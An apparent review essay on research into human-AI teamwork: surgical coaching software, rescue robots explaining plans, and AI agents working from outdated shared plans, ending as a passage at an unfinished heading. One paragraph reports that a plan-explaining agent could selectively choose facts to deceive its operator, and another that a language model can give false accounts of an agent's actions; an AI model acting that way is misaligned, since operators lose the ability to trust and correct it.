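Seo and colleagues tested the program on simulated teams, without clinicians. They wrote rules for how each person behaves, used them to generate 300 runs of each task, and gave the program the same rules to reason with. This is about the most favourable test possible, because a real resident won't follow the program's rules exactly.

In the protamine task, the resident had a misunderstanding in 155 of the 300 runs. The program detected 119 of these misunderstandings (76.8%) when the surgeon asked for the drug, before the resident could make the mistake. It was right in 66.3% of all runs, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 runs without a misunderstanding.

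At that moment the resident hadn't given any protamine, so the program had little evidence except how often the resident had spoken. Seo and colleagues had assumed that residents who understand the task ask for supervision and give updates more often, so in effect the program flagged quiet residents. The assumption is plausible, but the simulation can't test it because the researchers built it in.

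As with readback errors, the warnings would be much less reliable in practice, where mistakes are rare. At the same rates, if 10 residents in 1,000 had the wrong idea, the program would catch about eight and raise about 440 false alarms. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but more than 50 for each correct warning is probably too many.

When the program had the complete run, it always detected the misunderstanding, because a bolus shows up in the amount of drug given. By then it was too late to prevent the mistake, but in 31 runs the patient had no adverse reaction, and a record of such near misses could help the team before its next operation.

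In the tool task, the program detected 75.9% of misunderstandings when it analyzed seven steps around the request and 98.5% when it analyzed complete runs of about 30 steps. Seo and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this task.

### Learning the models and interrupting the team

Rules for how a real team behaves are difficult to write by hand. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) describes TIC, which learns such rules from recordings of earlier runs. Somebody has to label what each team member was trying to do in some of the recordings. TIC also allows for people changing their minds during a task, which the 2021 program didn't, and it interrupts the team with a recommendation.

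TIC was still tested with simulated team members. It identified their intentions correctly over 80% of the time in two tasks and around 60% in two others. With a suitable setting, its interruptions improved the result in all four tasks, but the simulated members always followed its advice.

In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a version of TIC with people. Each participant played two web games with a robot partner. In Movers, the pair had to carry three boxes to a truck as quickly as possible, and each box needed both of them. In Flood, they had 30 steps to rescue seven people, some of whom they could reach only by repairing a bridge together. The partners couldn't communicate and saw only part of the map, while the coach saw all of it.

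Forty participants provided the training data by marking where they intended to go. Another 60 took part in the trial, half of them with the coach. When Socratic estimated that an interruption was worthwhile, it paused the game and recommended a destination. Players had to click to continue but could ignore the advice.

| Average result | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 people rescued |
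| Score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 people rescued |
| Interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Players' rating of the coach, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |

The Movers score starts at 150 and drops by one point for each step and each interruption. Coached teams therefore finished about 16 steps sooner, but interruptions reduced that gain by about four points.

This is the best evidence that inferring intentions from actions can help a team with a human member, but it has weaknesses. The reported p-values (below 0.001 for Movers and 0.01 for Flood) seem to treat each group's 90 test games as independent, although each person played three, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The control group also had no coach, so part of the gain may come from getting advice based on a view of the whole map, rather than from detecting a disagreement. A coach that gave the same kind of advice at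 random moments would be a better comparison.

Seo and colleagues report that 77.8% of answers about the coach were positive for Movers and 57.8% for Flood. Players were least happy with its timing in Flood, and one complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

Socratic also recommends the plan it rates highest, even if the team agreed on a different one. In the games, the teams had no agreed plan for it to override. In an operating room, the surgeon may have a reason for her plan that is unavailable to the coach, as the helicopter commander did when he kept a drone in reserve.

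### When is it worth interrupting?

Socratic interrupts when the expected gain exceeds the cost of interrupting by a set margin:

expected score with the best plan − expected score with the current intentions > cost + margin

In Movers the cost was one step and the margin was five, so the coach spoke only if it expected to save more than six steps. In Flood the cost was zero and the margin was 0.1 people rescued. The coach therefore says nothing about disagreements that hardly affect the outcome, as was also the case under the cost threshold designed for the Munich mission planner.

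The rule has two simplifications that matter in an emergency. It treats the most probable intentions as certain, so a 60% chance of a misunderstanding counts as much as a 99% chance. It also doesn't compare interrupting now with interrupting a moment later, when the coach may have more information.

The two nurses show why the second comparison matters. Suppose fetching the wrong item would delay the operation by 120 seconds. An interruption is as bad as a 60-second delay, because everyone stops and the surgeon has to find her place again. A warning takes 5 seconds to deliver and works only if it arrives before the circulating nurse leaves the room. She has just turned towards the far side, so the probability of a misunderstanding is 60%. In 10 seconds the coach will see whether she passes the cabinet.

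If the coach interrupts now, it saves 0.60 × 120 − 60 = 12 seconds on average. If it waits, the chance that she walks past is 55%. If she does, the probability of a misunderstanding rises to 81%, and interrupting saves 0.81 × 120 − 60 = 37 seconds. If she stops at the cabinet, the probability falls to 34%, and it is better for the coach to stay silent. Waiting therefore saves 0.55 × 37, or about 20 seconds on average.

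| Time until she leaves the room | Interrupt now | Wait, then decide | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Saves 12 seconds | Saves 20 seconds | Wait |
| 12 seconds | Saves 12 seconds | Saves nothing, too late to warn her | Interrupt now |
| 3 seconds | Loses 60 seconds | Saves nothing, too late to warn her | Stay silent |

As the deadline gets shorter, the coach first speaks sooner, on weaker evidence, and then stays silent because a warning can no longer help. A fixed confidence threshold can't produce this pattern. If the coach had to be 80% confident before speaking, similar to an option Seo and colleagues tried in TIC, it would wait in the second row and miss the chance to give a useful warning.

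The penalty for an interruption is also easier to set in a game. Socratic counted an interruption as one step in Movers and as none in Flood, however long the player took to read the message, because the game was paused. An operation can't always stop while the team reads.

Protamine is different because the possible harm is so large. If a reaction is 1,000 times as bad as a short question, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misunderstanding exceeds 0.1%. The team then hardly needs a program to decide whom to ask, since the surgeon could ask every resident, before they start, how they will give the drug.

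### When actions are not enough

Many actions fit more than one plan. In Movers, a player carrying a box is almost certainly going to the truck, but a player with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. The coach's uncertainty is greatest when people are still choosing what to do next, which is also when advice would help them most.

Other actions reveal a disagreement too late. In the simulated protamine task, the first clear sign of the misunderstanding is the bolus itself, which delivers the whole dose at once. A routine that makes people show their intention earlier can fix this, though a better algorithm can't. Asking the resident to state the dose and rate does this, and a readback from the circulating nurse before she sets off would too.

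The 2021 program also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the surgeon and the resident both wrongly expected a bolus, it would report nothing.

TIC is harder to apply to larger teams. *An Open-Source, Interoperable Architecture for Generating Real-Time Surgical Team Cognitive Alerts* describes heart surgery as the work of four groups of two or three people. If each of ten people can understand the next step in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, and TIC would have to estimate the outcome of each in every possible situation.

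### What has reached real operating rooms

No published study appears to have tested this kind of coach during a real operation. The studies with heart-surgery staff measure other things.

In *Misalignment of Cognitive Processes within Cardiac Surgery Teams*, Harari, Dias and colleagues interviewed three surgeons, three anaesthetists and three perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine) while showing them video of a bypass operation. For each step, they counted how often each profession mentioned things such as decisions and critical communications, and used the difference between the counts as a misalignment score. Steps with higher scores also tended to be more mentally demanding (a correlation of 0.42). But the score doesn't really measure disagreement. If two people each mention five decisions, their score is zero even if they would make every decision differently, and people with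 different jobs have good reasons to mention different things.

Other studies use heart-rate data from real operations. *Analysis of Mirrored Psychophysiological Change of Cardiac Surgery Team Members* (Kennedy-Metz, Dias and colleagues, 2020) looks for simultaneous peaks in different members' data and suggests that these may reflect shared mental models. *The Cognitive Relevance of a Formal Pre-incision Time-out in Surgery* (Kennedy-Metz, Dias and Zenati, 2021) uses such data from six operations to study the pause in which the team goes over the plan before the first cut. Simultaneous peaks are weak evidence of agreement, because a sudden bleed would alarm everyone whether or not they had the same plan.

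The newest data come from clinical staff operating on an artificial knee. In *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics*, De Luca, Longa and Passerini (2026) had three people rate teamwork in short clips from 0 to 6. Communication got a 4 or 5 in 62.7% of the clips, but monitoring, which includes awareness of events, got a 1 or 2 in 46.6%. Teams can evidently communicate well and still lose track of what is happening. The raters also marked the event that most harmed teamwork in each clip, and these labels could help train a future coach.

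The earlier study of the simulated knee operations predicted whether an operation would be slow, medium or fast, and which changes in behaviour might speed it up. It used only 14 complete operations, two of them slow and two fast. De Luca and colleagues observed that operations tended to go faster when the surgeon avoided unnecessary conversation. A coach that rewarded only speed might therefore discourage questions that expose a misunderstanding.

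In a trial in real operating rooms, a surgeon who worked both with and without the coach could carry habits learned from it into the operations without it, which would make the coach's effect look smaller than it is. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends assigning whole hospitals or individual surgeons to one condition at a time, and measuring patient outcomes as well as the software's accuracy.

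## A rescue robot with a different map: explaining, asking or adapting

In most of the earlier cases, people knew about a change that was missing from the software's information. A robot inside a damaged building may instead have information that its operator lacks. For example, it may drive past a corridor because it has detected rubble there. If the operator believes the corridor is clear, the robot's plan looks like a mistake. The plan is right, and the operator's understanding of the building needs correcting.

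In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied this situation in a simulated search and rescue. The robot and the operator, who stays outside, start with the same floor plan. Rubble then blocks some passages, and collapsed walls open others. The robot finds these changes as it moves, but reporting every one would overload the operator, who is also running the rest of the operation. Instead, the robot can report only the changes that explain its plan, or it can choose a plan the operator expects.

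### The smallest explanation

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by telling the listener only the facts on which their model and the planner's differ. A model here is the content of the PDDL files. In the rescue setting, the two models differ only in the starting facts, such as which passages are clear.

Let R be the robot's model and H the operator's idea of it. C(π, X) is the cost of plan π in model X, and C*(X) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot's plan is the best one in R, but it looks wrong to the operator because C(π, H) is greater than C*(H). An explanation is a set of changes E, each of which corrects H on one point, such that

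C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Once the operator has made the changes, no plan looks better than the robot's. The smallest explanation is the one with the fewest changes.

Suppose the robot has to get from the entrance to room B as quickly as possible.

| Route to B | Time if clear | Operator's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 3 minutes | Clear | Blocked |
| Workshop, then storeroom | 4 minutes | Workshop blocked, storeroom clear | Workshop clear, storeroom blocked |
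| East corridor | 6 minutes | Clear | Clear |

The operator sees the robot take the east corridor, a route twice as long as the best one on his map. The robot's map differs from his in three places, but correcting one difference is enough to explain the robot's choice.

| What the robot tells the operator | Best route on his corrected map | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North corridor, 3 minutes | No |
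| North corridor blocked | East corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |
| North corridor blocked, workshop clear | Workshop and storeroom, 4 minutes | No |
| North corridor blocked, storeroom blocked | East corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |
| All three differences | East corridor, 6 minutes | Yes |

The second row is the smallest complete explanation, where "complete" means that it makes the robot's plan look best, not that it includes every difference. Its weakness, shown in the third row, is that one more true fact makes the plan look wrong again. If a firefighter reports over the radio that the workshop is clear, the operator will wonder why the robot isn't using it.

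The fourth row is the smallest *lasting* explanation (the researchers call it monotonic), which still holds if the operator later learns about the workshop. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend this kind for long missions, in which the robot must explain several plans. In a rescue, where news arrives from many people, the second fact seems worth the few extra seconds.

Telling the operator every difference gives him a complete and lasting explanation, but it includes facts he doesn't need. The researchers also define a "plan patch", which covers only the differences that affect the plan's actions. Here it would be empty, because both maps show the east corridor as clear. A plan patch shows that a plan can work, but not necessarily that it is the best one.

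Finding the smallest explanation takes much more computation than listing all the differences, because the program has to solve a planning problem for each set of changes it tries. Three differences give eight possible sets, and ten give 1,024.

### Taking the route the operator expects

The alternative is to choose a plan that costs the robot more but looks sensible on the operator's map. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, combine the two approaches. Their program chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

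number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is how much more a plan costs than the robot's best plan, and α is the number of facts that count as much as one unit of extra cost. The 2018 study reports typical values for three kinds of plan, and the last column gives the formula's result for each.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost to the robot | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
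| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Plan the person expects | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |

With these numbers, the program would choose the robot's best plan if α is above 0.5, the compromise if α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the expected plan if α is below that range. The figures come from different sets of cases, so these thresholds are only illustrative. But the figures show that avoiding an explanation by following the expected plan can almost triple the plan's cost.

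Sometimes the expected plan isn't possible. In one demonstration, the operator expected a route that was no longer available. The robot could take an efficient route through a newly opened passage, which required three corrections to the operator's map. Or it could clear some rubble and follow a route closer to the expected one, which still required one correction.

When the robot follows the plan the operator expects, it also leaves his map uncorrected. He has no reason to question the route, so he may later send a medic into a passage the robot has already found blocked. A short explanation has a milder form of the same problem, because it leaves out facts that don't affect the robot's plan but may matter to someone else's. The robot should report a blocked passage if anyone on the team might use it, even when its own plan needs no explanation.

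### How people explained plans and judged them

In the first of two studies, Chakraborti and colleagues asked students to take the robot's role. Each student received 12 plans, the true map and a teammate's faulty one, and marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and the best available. The 12 students with no limit on what they could say mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible and mostly gave the smallest complete explanation.

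People can evidently find short explanations, but they don't give them unless asked. The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the maps had too few differences to make a full list burdensome, and that nobody was short of time.

The researchers had shown participants how to mark corrections on the map, so the study doesn't establish that people naturally explain plans this way. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were enough. Many added written remarks, some comparing the plan's cost with an alternative's. An explanation such as "North is blocked, and the workshop route doesn't get through either" answers the operator's likely question more directly than a corrected map does.

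In the second study, 27 people played the operator and judged 12 plans each. They could call a plan the best available or merely workable, ask for an explanation first, or pass. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Asking for an explanation deducted 5 points. The stated penalty for calling an impossible plan workable was 400 points, though none of the plans was impossible.

Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able" to make the right choice. For complete explanations the right answer was always "best available", so someone who simply trusted the robot would also have been right. A better test is the four or five maps (the paper gives both numbers) on which the plan patch could not show that the plan was best. People generally judged these correctly too, which suggests that they were using the explanations.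 But the accuracy figures include only those who asked, and no comparison group judged the same plans without explanations, so the figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

Most participants found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the robot never proposed an impossible plan, so these responses aren't evidence that participants learned when to trust it.

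The results on when people ask are more useful for design. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The scoring partly explains this. A player who believes an answer has probability p of being right expects 70p − 20 points from answering immediately, and 45 points from asking first if the explanation settles the matter. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the player is more than 93% sure.

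A later version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* also reports the opposite error, with participants failing to ask for an explanation about 40% of the time when the plan wasn't the best on their map. They may not have noticed the better route, since people don't compare every route the way a planner does. A robot that explains only on request would leave many of these differences undiscovered. The exact rates are uncertain because the 2018 version reports 447 plans, while 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324.

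### When the robot has the wrong idea of the operator's map

So far the robot has known exactly which map the operator had. This was true in the studies because the researchers drew both maps. In a real rescue, it is a reasonable assumption at the start, when everyone has the same floor plan, but it becomes less reasonable with each radio call the robot doesn't hear. The robot's copy of the operator's map can then go out of date, as a stored plan can.

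*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* describes two ways to manage without this knowledge. A *conformant* explanation works for every map the operator might have. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the operator knows about the north corridor or the workshop, but is certain he thinks the storeroom is clear. He could then have any of four maps.

| Operator already knows about | Facts he still needs |
|---|---|
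| Neither | North corridor blocked |
| Workshop only | North corridor blocked, storeroom blocked |
| North corridor only | None |
| Both | Storeroom blocked |

If the robot mentions only the north corridor, the explanation works in the first and third cases. If it also mentions the storeroom, the explanation works in all four. This fuller explanation is the same as the lasting explanation from the earlier example, because both explanations have to allow for the operator knowing about the workshop.

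The disadvantage is that the operator may hear things he already knows, which can annoy him and may reduce his trust. A *conditional* explanation avoids this by asking first. In one example, the robot asks if the person knows that a path has collapsed, and a "yes" makes further explanation unnecessary. Asking helps when one answer can replace several facts. But for a single blocked corridor, "do you know that the north corridor is blocked?" takes longer to say than "the north corridor is blocked", and the operator also has to answer.

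The same method can produce one explanation for several people. In another demonstration, an operator outside and a teammate inside had maps with different errors. Three corrections explained the robot's plan to both, although only the teammate inside needed one of the three. Hearing the same explanation also helps the two people stay in agreement.

If an explanation doesn't satisfy the operator, the robot should conclude that its idea of his map is wrong and ask for more information. Its own map may be wrong too, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge. If the operator has just heard that the floor of the east corridor is giving way, his objection to the robot's plan is correct and another explanation would waste time. Model reconciliation as defined above moves the person's model towards the robot's, so a rescue team also needs a way for the operator to correct the robot's map.

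Software that models what someone believes could also mislead them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, notes that an agent could use the same framework to hide its intentions or deceive people. The formal definition prevents false explanations only by requiring every change to agree with the robot's model. The robot could still choose facts that make its plan look good and leave out others. A sensible safeguard would be to give the operator a complete record of the differences on request.

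### Adapt, announce, explain or ask

*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) treats the person as a partner who also acts. In its example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person prepares coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this. The robot can wait for the person's choice and fetch the matching container, announce that the drink will be coffee, explain the rule, or ask which drink the person has chosen.

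The same choices arise in a rescue:

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt | The person's next step still allows a workable plan | The medic heads for A, so the robot inspects A first |
| Announce | Several plans would work and somebody has to pick one | "I'm starting with B" |
| Explain | The person believes an unworkable plan is possible | "The north corridor is blocked" |
| Ask | The robot can't tell which plan the person has chosen | "Which room are you going to first?" |

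Zhang and Williams' program, EPike, keeps several possible versions of the task's rules. It records which version each agent finds most plausible, and can also represent what one agent believes about another's beliefs. An announcement adds a condition to every version, so announcing coffee rules out juice in all of them. An explanation tells the others what the robot believes. They may then drop the versions that conflict with it, but the program allows for a listener who doesn't trust the robot and keeps the old belief.

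To choose its next step, EPike simulates how the task might continue over the next three physical actions. It predicts the person's actions from the person's own beliefs, so it can foresee that someone who doesn't know the rule may pick up the wrong drink. It scores each possible continuation from 0 to 1. Because communication takes effort, EPike multiplies the score by 0.9 for explaining or asking and by 0.85 for announcing. Waiting and acting have no penalty.

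Suppose that adapting to the medic has a 70% chance of success and that a single explanation would make success certain. In a simplified version of the scoring, adapting scores 0.70 and explaining scores 0.90, so the robot explains. If adapting had a 95% chance, the robot would say nothing. EPike also gives any action that would surprise the other agent a score of zero, so it explains such actions first. This would help with the 40% of cases in which participants in the earlier study didn't ask.

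The researchers tested EPike on pairs of simulated agents. The tasks were variations of the breakfast example, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences in which the agents disagreed about up to three rules. They compared it with their own version of Pike, an older program that adapts to its partner but assumes everyone has the same beliefs. Given enough computing time, EPike succeeded more often on the random tasks, and failed less often at every time limit.

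When EPike failed, it was usually because it hadn't found a good action in time and did nothing. In the kitchen, doing nothing is safer than taking a wrong action, but a rescue robot that stops in a corridor can also endanger a casualty. Zhang and Williams suggest letting EPike take the next best action after a long wait. The team needs EPike most when there are many disagreements, but its computing time rose steeply with their number.

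No people took part, so the tests don't show whether a person would understand or believe the robot's messages. Two of the program's assumptions also fit a rescue poorly. The first is that every agent sees every action, which isn't true when the robot and the medic are in different rooms. The second is that no decision belongs to anyone in particular, so a robot's announcement can settle a choice for the whole team. In a rescue team with a leader, the robot should suggest the order of the rooms and let the leader decide.

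### Two robots with one record

Another approach is to give the machines a common record to work from. Scheutz and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2017, covering each team member's abilities, role and obligations, and the state of the task and the equipment. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested part of the framework with people in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020).

Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft with two robots. The main task was to mark landmarks on a map as a rover on Mars announced their positions. Meanwhile, tubes in three parts of the ship kept getting damaged. The astronaut had to turn off a damaged tube so that a robot could repair it, and could direct the robots by voice. In one group of 13 people, the robots shared a knowledge base. In the other group, also of 13, each robot had its own, and the astronaut could tell either robot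 what the other was doing.

| Average result | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run (longer is better) | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Accuracy in marking landmarks | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. The robots with separate knowledge more often ended up in the same part of the ship, or went to a part where the other robot had just finished. Each such move wasted about 30 seconds.

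Gervits and colleagues excluded ten of their 36 participants. They judged that eight of the ten had failed to follow the instructions, because their runs were very short or they scored zero on the landmark task. Excluding people because of their results on the measures under study can distort a comparison, especially with groups this small. The gains are large enough to be encouraging, but the experiment needs repeating.

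The improvement came from agreement between the robots rather than agreement with the astronaut. The shared record didn't contain the astronaut's beliefs or goals, which the researchers leave for future work, and the participants didn't feel better informed. For a rescue team, the experiment supports connecting two robots so that they share the information that the north corridor is blocked, but it doesn't show that the operator will also know about the blockage.

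Participants in both groups generally didn't give the robots information, although the instructions allowed it and doing so would have helped those with separate robots. They were busy with the map, much as the air traffic controllers had been too busy to type, even though these participants only had to speak.

Srivastava and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few studies had tried to measure shared mental models between people and autonomous systems, partly because the system's mental model is hard to define. Gervits and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring performance, so their result doesn't show whether the person and the robots understood the task more similarly.

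### Explaining before and after the mission

When time is short in an emergency, the briefest explanations are the easiest to justify. Saying "North corridor blocked" takes about two seconds, while the robot could lose several minutes if the operator sends it back there. Longer explanations are harder to justify. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that explanations may directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review and process them, and an operator directing a rescue often doesn't.

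One option is to do most of the explaining in a briefing before the mission and a debriefing afterwards, and to keep messages short during the mission. Airline crews that planned during the calm part of a flight needed fewer commands later, which makes this approach plausible for human teams. There is less evidence for teams that include AI.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a debriefing tool for such teams. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can place blocks, so the agent helps by fetching materials and making tools. The software records both players' views and a log of events, including which rule the agent was following at each point. Afterwards the person can replay the video and ask GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, about the agent's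 behaviour. GPT-4 answers using the log and a description of the agent.

The method follows military debriefings, in which people review a mission alone and then together, and sort errors by whether they arose in perception, decision-making or execution. Sorting errors this way would also help a rescue team. If the robot took a strange route because its map was different, the team needs a better way to share map changes. If the robot and the team had the same map, the team needs to look at how the robot weighs its options. However, Gu and colleagues present the tool and the test environment as their contributions, and do not claim to have measured an improvement in teamwork.

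A language model can also give a clear but false account of what the agent did. Gu and colleagues cite two studies of explanations generated from robot logs, and both found problems with accuracy. The studies used older models, but a false account is a particular problem in a debriefing, because the person will take it into the next mission. Showing the log entry and the video beside each answer would let the person check the answer.

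A debriefing can leave out some facts that an explanation during the mission would need, as some participants in Chakraborti and colleagues' first study pointed out. An operator who watches the robot drive through a passage he thought was blocked can correct his own map. But watching it take the east corridor doesn't tell him what was wrong with the north one, so the debriefing still has to cover the routes the robot avoided.

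A briefing can't include rubble that nobody has found yet, but it can make the robot's later actions easier to interpret. Suppose the team has been told that the robot always takes the fastest passable route. When it turns into the east corridor, which takes 6 minutes, the operator can work out without any message that both faster routes are blocked. This depends on the robot still having the same goal and rules as at the briefing. The National Academies warn that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of a system that keeps learning. If the robot has since changed how it chooses routes, the operator will draw the wrong conclusion from the same turn.

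## Research teams and AI agents that work from a written plan

A briefing helps only while the goal and the rules stay the same, and in research and office work these often change within days. Teams in these settings now give AI agents a plan, a specification or a set of notes in a shared folder. The agents work from these files, sometimes for hours, while the team keeps making decisions in meetings and calls. Everyone on the team can open the files, unlike the map inside the rescue robot, but the files still go out of date if nobody updates them after a decision.

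### How an agent uses a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name. A person types in a task, and a language model called the Orchestrator asks a question if the task seems unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the program that will carry it out, such as one that browses the web or one that writes code. The person can edit the steps or ask for a different plan, and work begins only when they accept it.

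From then on, the Orchestrator tracks the current step. In each round, it uses the task, the plan and the current step to judge whether the step is finished and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, perhaps because a product has sold out, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the person to approve it.

This loop detects problems that arise during the work, but a requirement that the team has dropped doesn't cause any. The agent can build the unwanted part without error, and each round will show that the work is on plan. The team's decision enters the loop only if somebody interrupts and types it in.

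*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside the document where researchers already write, and both the person and the agent can edit the plan and carry out its steps. People then see the plan more often and have more chances to notice an outdated step. But somebody still has to type in any decision made on a call.

### Three teams whose files fell behind

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe how this happened in three teams in 2026. The first was a small scientific team working with biological data, and the study followed four of its members from March to June. They kept slides, notes, data definitions and specifications in a shared folder, and agents wrote analysis code from the specifications. Before finishing a specification, the team often gathered around a screen while an agent asked them one question at a time. Once, three people gave three different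 answers to the same question, so the team found the disagreement before any code depended on it.

But much of the discussion that settled such questions was never included in the prompt or the specification. When one specialist passed agent-written code to another, the code often showed what the analysis did but not why. The folder also didn't highlight changes, and people didn't always check it for updates.

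The second team, whose seven participants did machine-learning research, relied on weekly meetings and a review every two weeks. Members sometimes thought they shared an objective but understood its priorities or success criteria differently, and they often found out only at the next meeting. Agents made this problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow, and nothing compared this output with what the team intended.

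The third case is the researchers' own team, which kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in one repository. Its agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but the team's thinking often changed in meetings without anyone updating those files. The repository held transcripts of all 186 meetings, so it usually contained the new decisions, but people found it hard to tell which material an agent was using.

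Lindley and colleagues describe a common cycle in which people build enough agreement to start, act on it, drift apart as the work changes, and then rebuild their agreement. The danger is greatest at what they call consequential moments, when somebody acts on a file that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work.

The cycle plausibly describes these cases, though AI helped to analyse the first two. The framework still needs a prospective test, in which researchers could give it to some teams and not others and count how often each group's agents work from an outdated plan.

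### A dropped requirement

Suppose a research team wants to send a follow-up survey to 400 volunteers. On Monday it writes this plan for an agent:

```
Goal: find out how sleep affects people's work
1. Build a questionnaire (sleep, work, household income)
2. Write analysis code for all three sections
3. Email the questionnaire to all 400 volunteers
4. Draft a report from the first replies
```

On Tuesday morning the team decides to drop the income section because many volunteers quit at that point last year. Nobody edits the file. The agent starts at 10:00, sends the emails at 12:00 and finishes its draft at 13:00. The times in this table are invented.

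| When somebody checks the plan | Time to check | Person's time to repair | Agent's work to redo | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, before the agent starts | 3 minutes | 1 minute | None | None |
| 12:00, before the emails go out | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | None |
| 13:00, at the end | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | Volunteers have received the income questions, and some may have quit |

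The early check takes three minutes whether or not the plan is out of date. If the plan is out of date, the check saves four minutes of somebody's time and 40 minutes of the agent's, compared with finding the mistake at noon. If people are waiting for the questionnaire, so that the agent's minutes count as much as theirs, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an outdated line is above 3/44, or about 7%. If nobody is waiting and the agent costs almost nothing to run, the chance must be above 3/4.

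The noon check takes longer, but it comes just before the first step that the team can't undo. Finding a mistake then instead of at 13:00 saves 55 minutes of somebody's time, so on that basis alone the check is worth doing if the chance of a mistake is above 18%. If the team also counts the loss of volunteers as equal to ten hours of work, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. Cheaper and faster agents reduce the value of the early check, but they don't prevent the loss of volunteers.

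Mozannar and colleagues argue that resolving a misunderstanding before an agent starts takes much less work than correcting it afterwards. That is true of this mistake, but a check before the agent starts can't catch a decision the team makes at 11:00. A team that will check only once should probably do so just before the first irreversible step.

Magentic-UI has a safeguard at about this point. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software asks for approval before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a language model decides whether to ask before one that is possibly irreversible. In the survey example, though, a request to approve 400 emails would not reveal the problem, because the team still wants to send them. The request would have to show the questionnaire and any decisions the team has made since somebody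 last edited the plan.

Most of Lindley and colleagues' eight design recommendations would help here. They want software to show whether a goal is still current instead of just retrieving it, to show this only to people whose work depends on it, and to prompt reviews at consequential moments, in proportion to the stakes. They also recommend recording the reasons for decisions. If the team had written in the file that income questions make volunteers quit, an agent would have reason to leave a salary question out of the work section too. Their other advice is to make clear who must verify what, to leave real disagreements visible, to have agents ask when an answer would change the next step, and to maintain the team's conventions, such as who updates the plan.

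### Do written instructions help?

Software teams often give coding agents a context file, usually called AGENTS.md, with an overview of the project and standing instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help by giving four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written one. The agents solved 2.4% more tasks with the developers' files than without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by language models raised costs by 20% or more and slightly reduced success, though that reduction could also be chance.

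The agents did follow the instructions, however. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents that follow current instructions this closely would probably follow outdated ones too, though the study didn't test that.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each agent worked without a file, with the complete file, or with notes it could look up. Claude solved 53% to 56% of the tasks across the three conditions. GPT-5.5 solved 53% to 59% and did best without a file. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-percentage-point difference. Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly succeeded and found that they usually failed because of a programming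 or design mistake, rather than a missing fact about the project.

Both studies gave the agent a description of each task, and Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite theirs to make them precise. The agents therefore had little need to know what a team had decided elsewhere, so the results are better evidence about background information than about plans. A more relevant experiment would give an agent a plan with one outdated requirement and a transcript of the meeting where the team dropped it, then count how often the agent follows the plan and how often it follows the transcript.

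### Would the agent ask?

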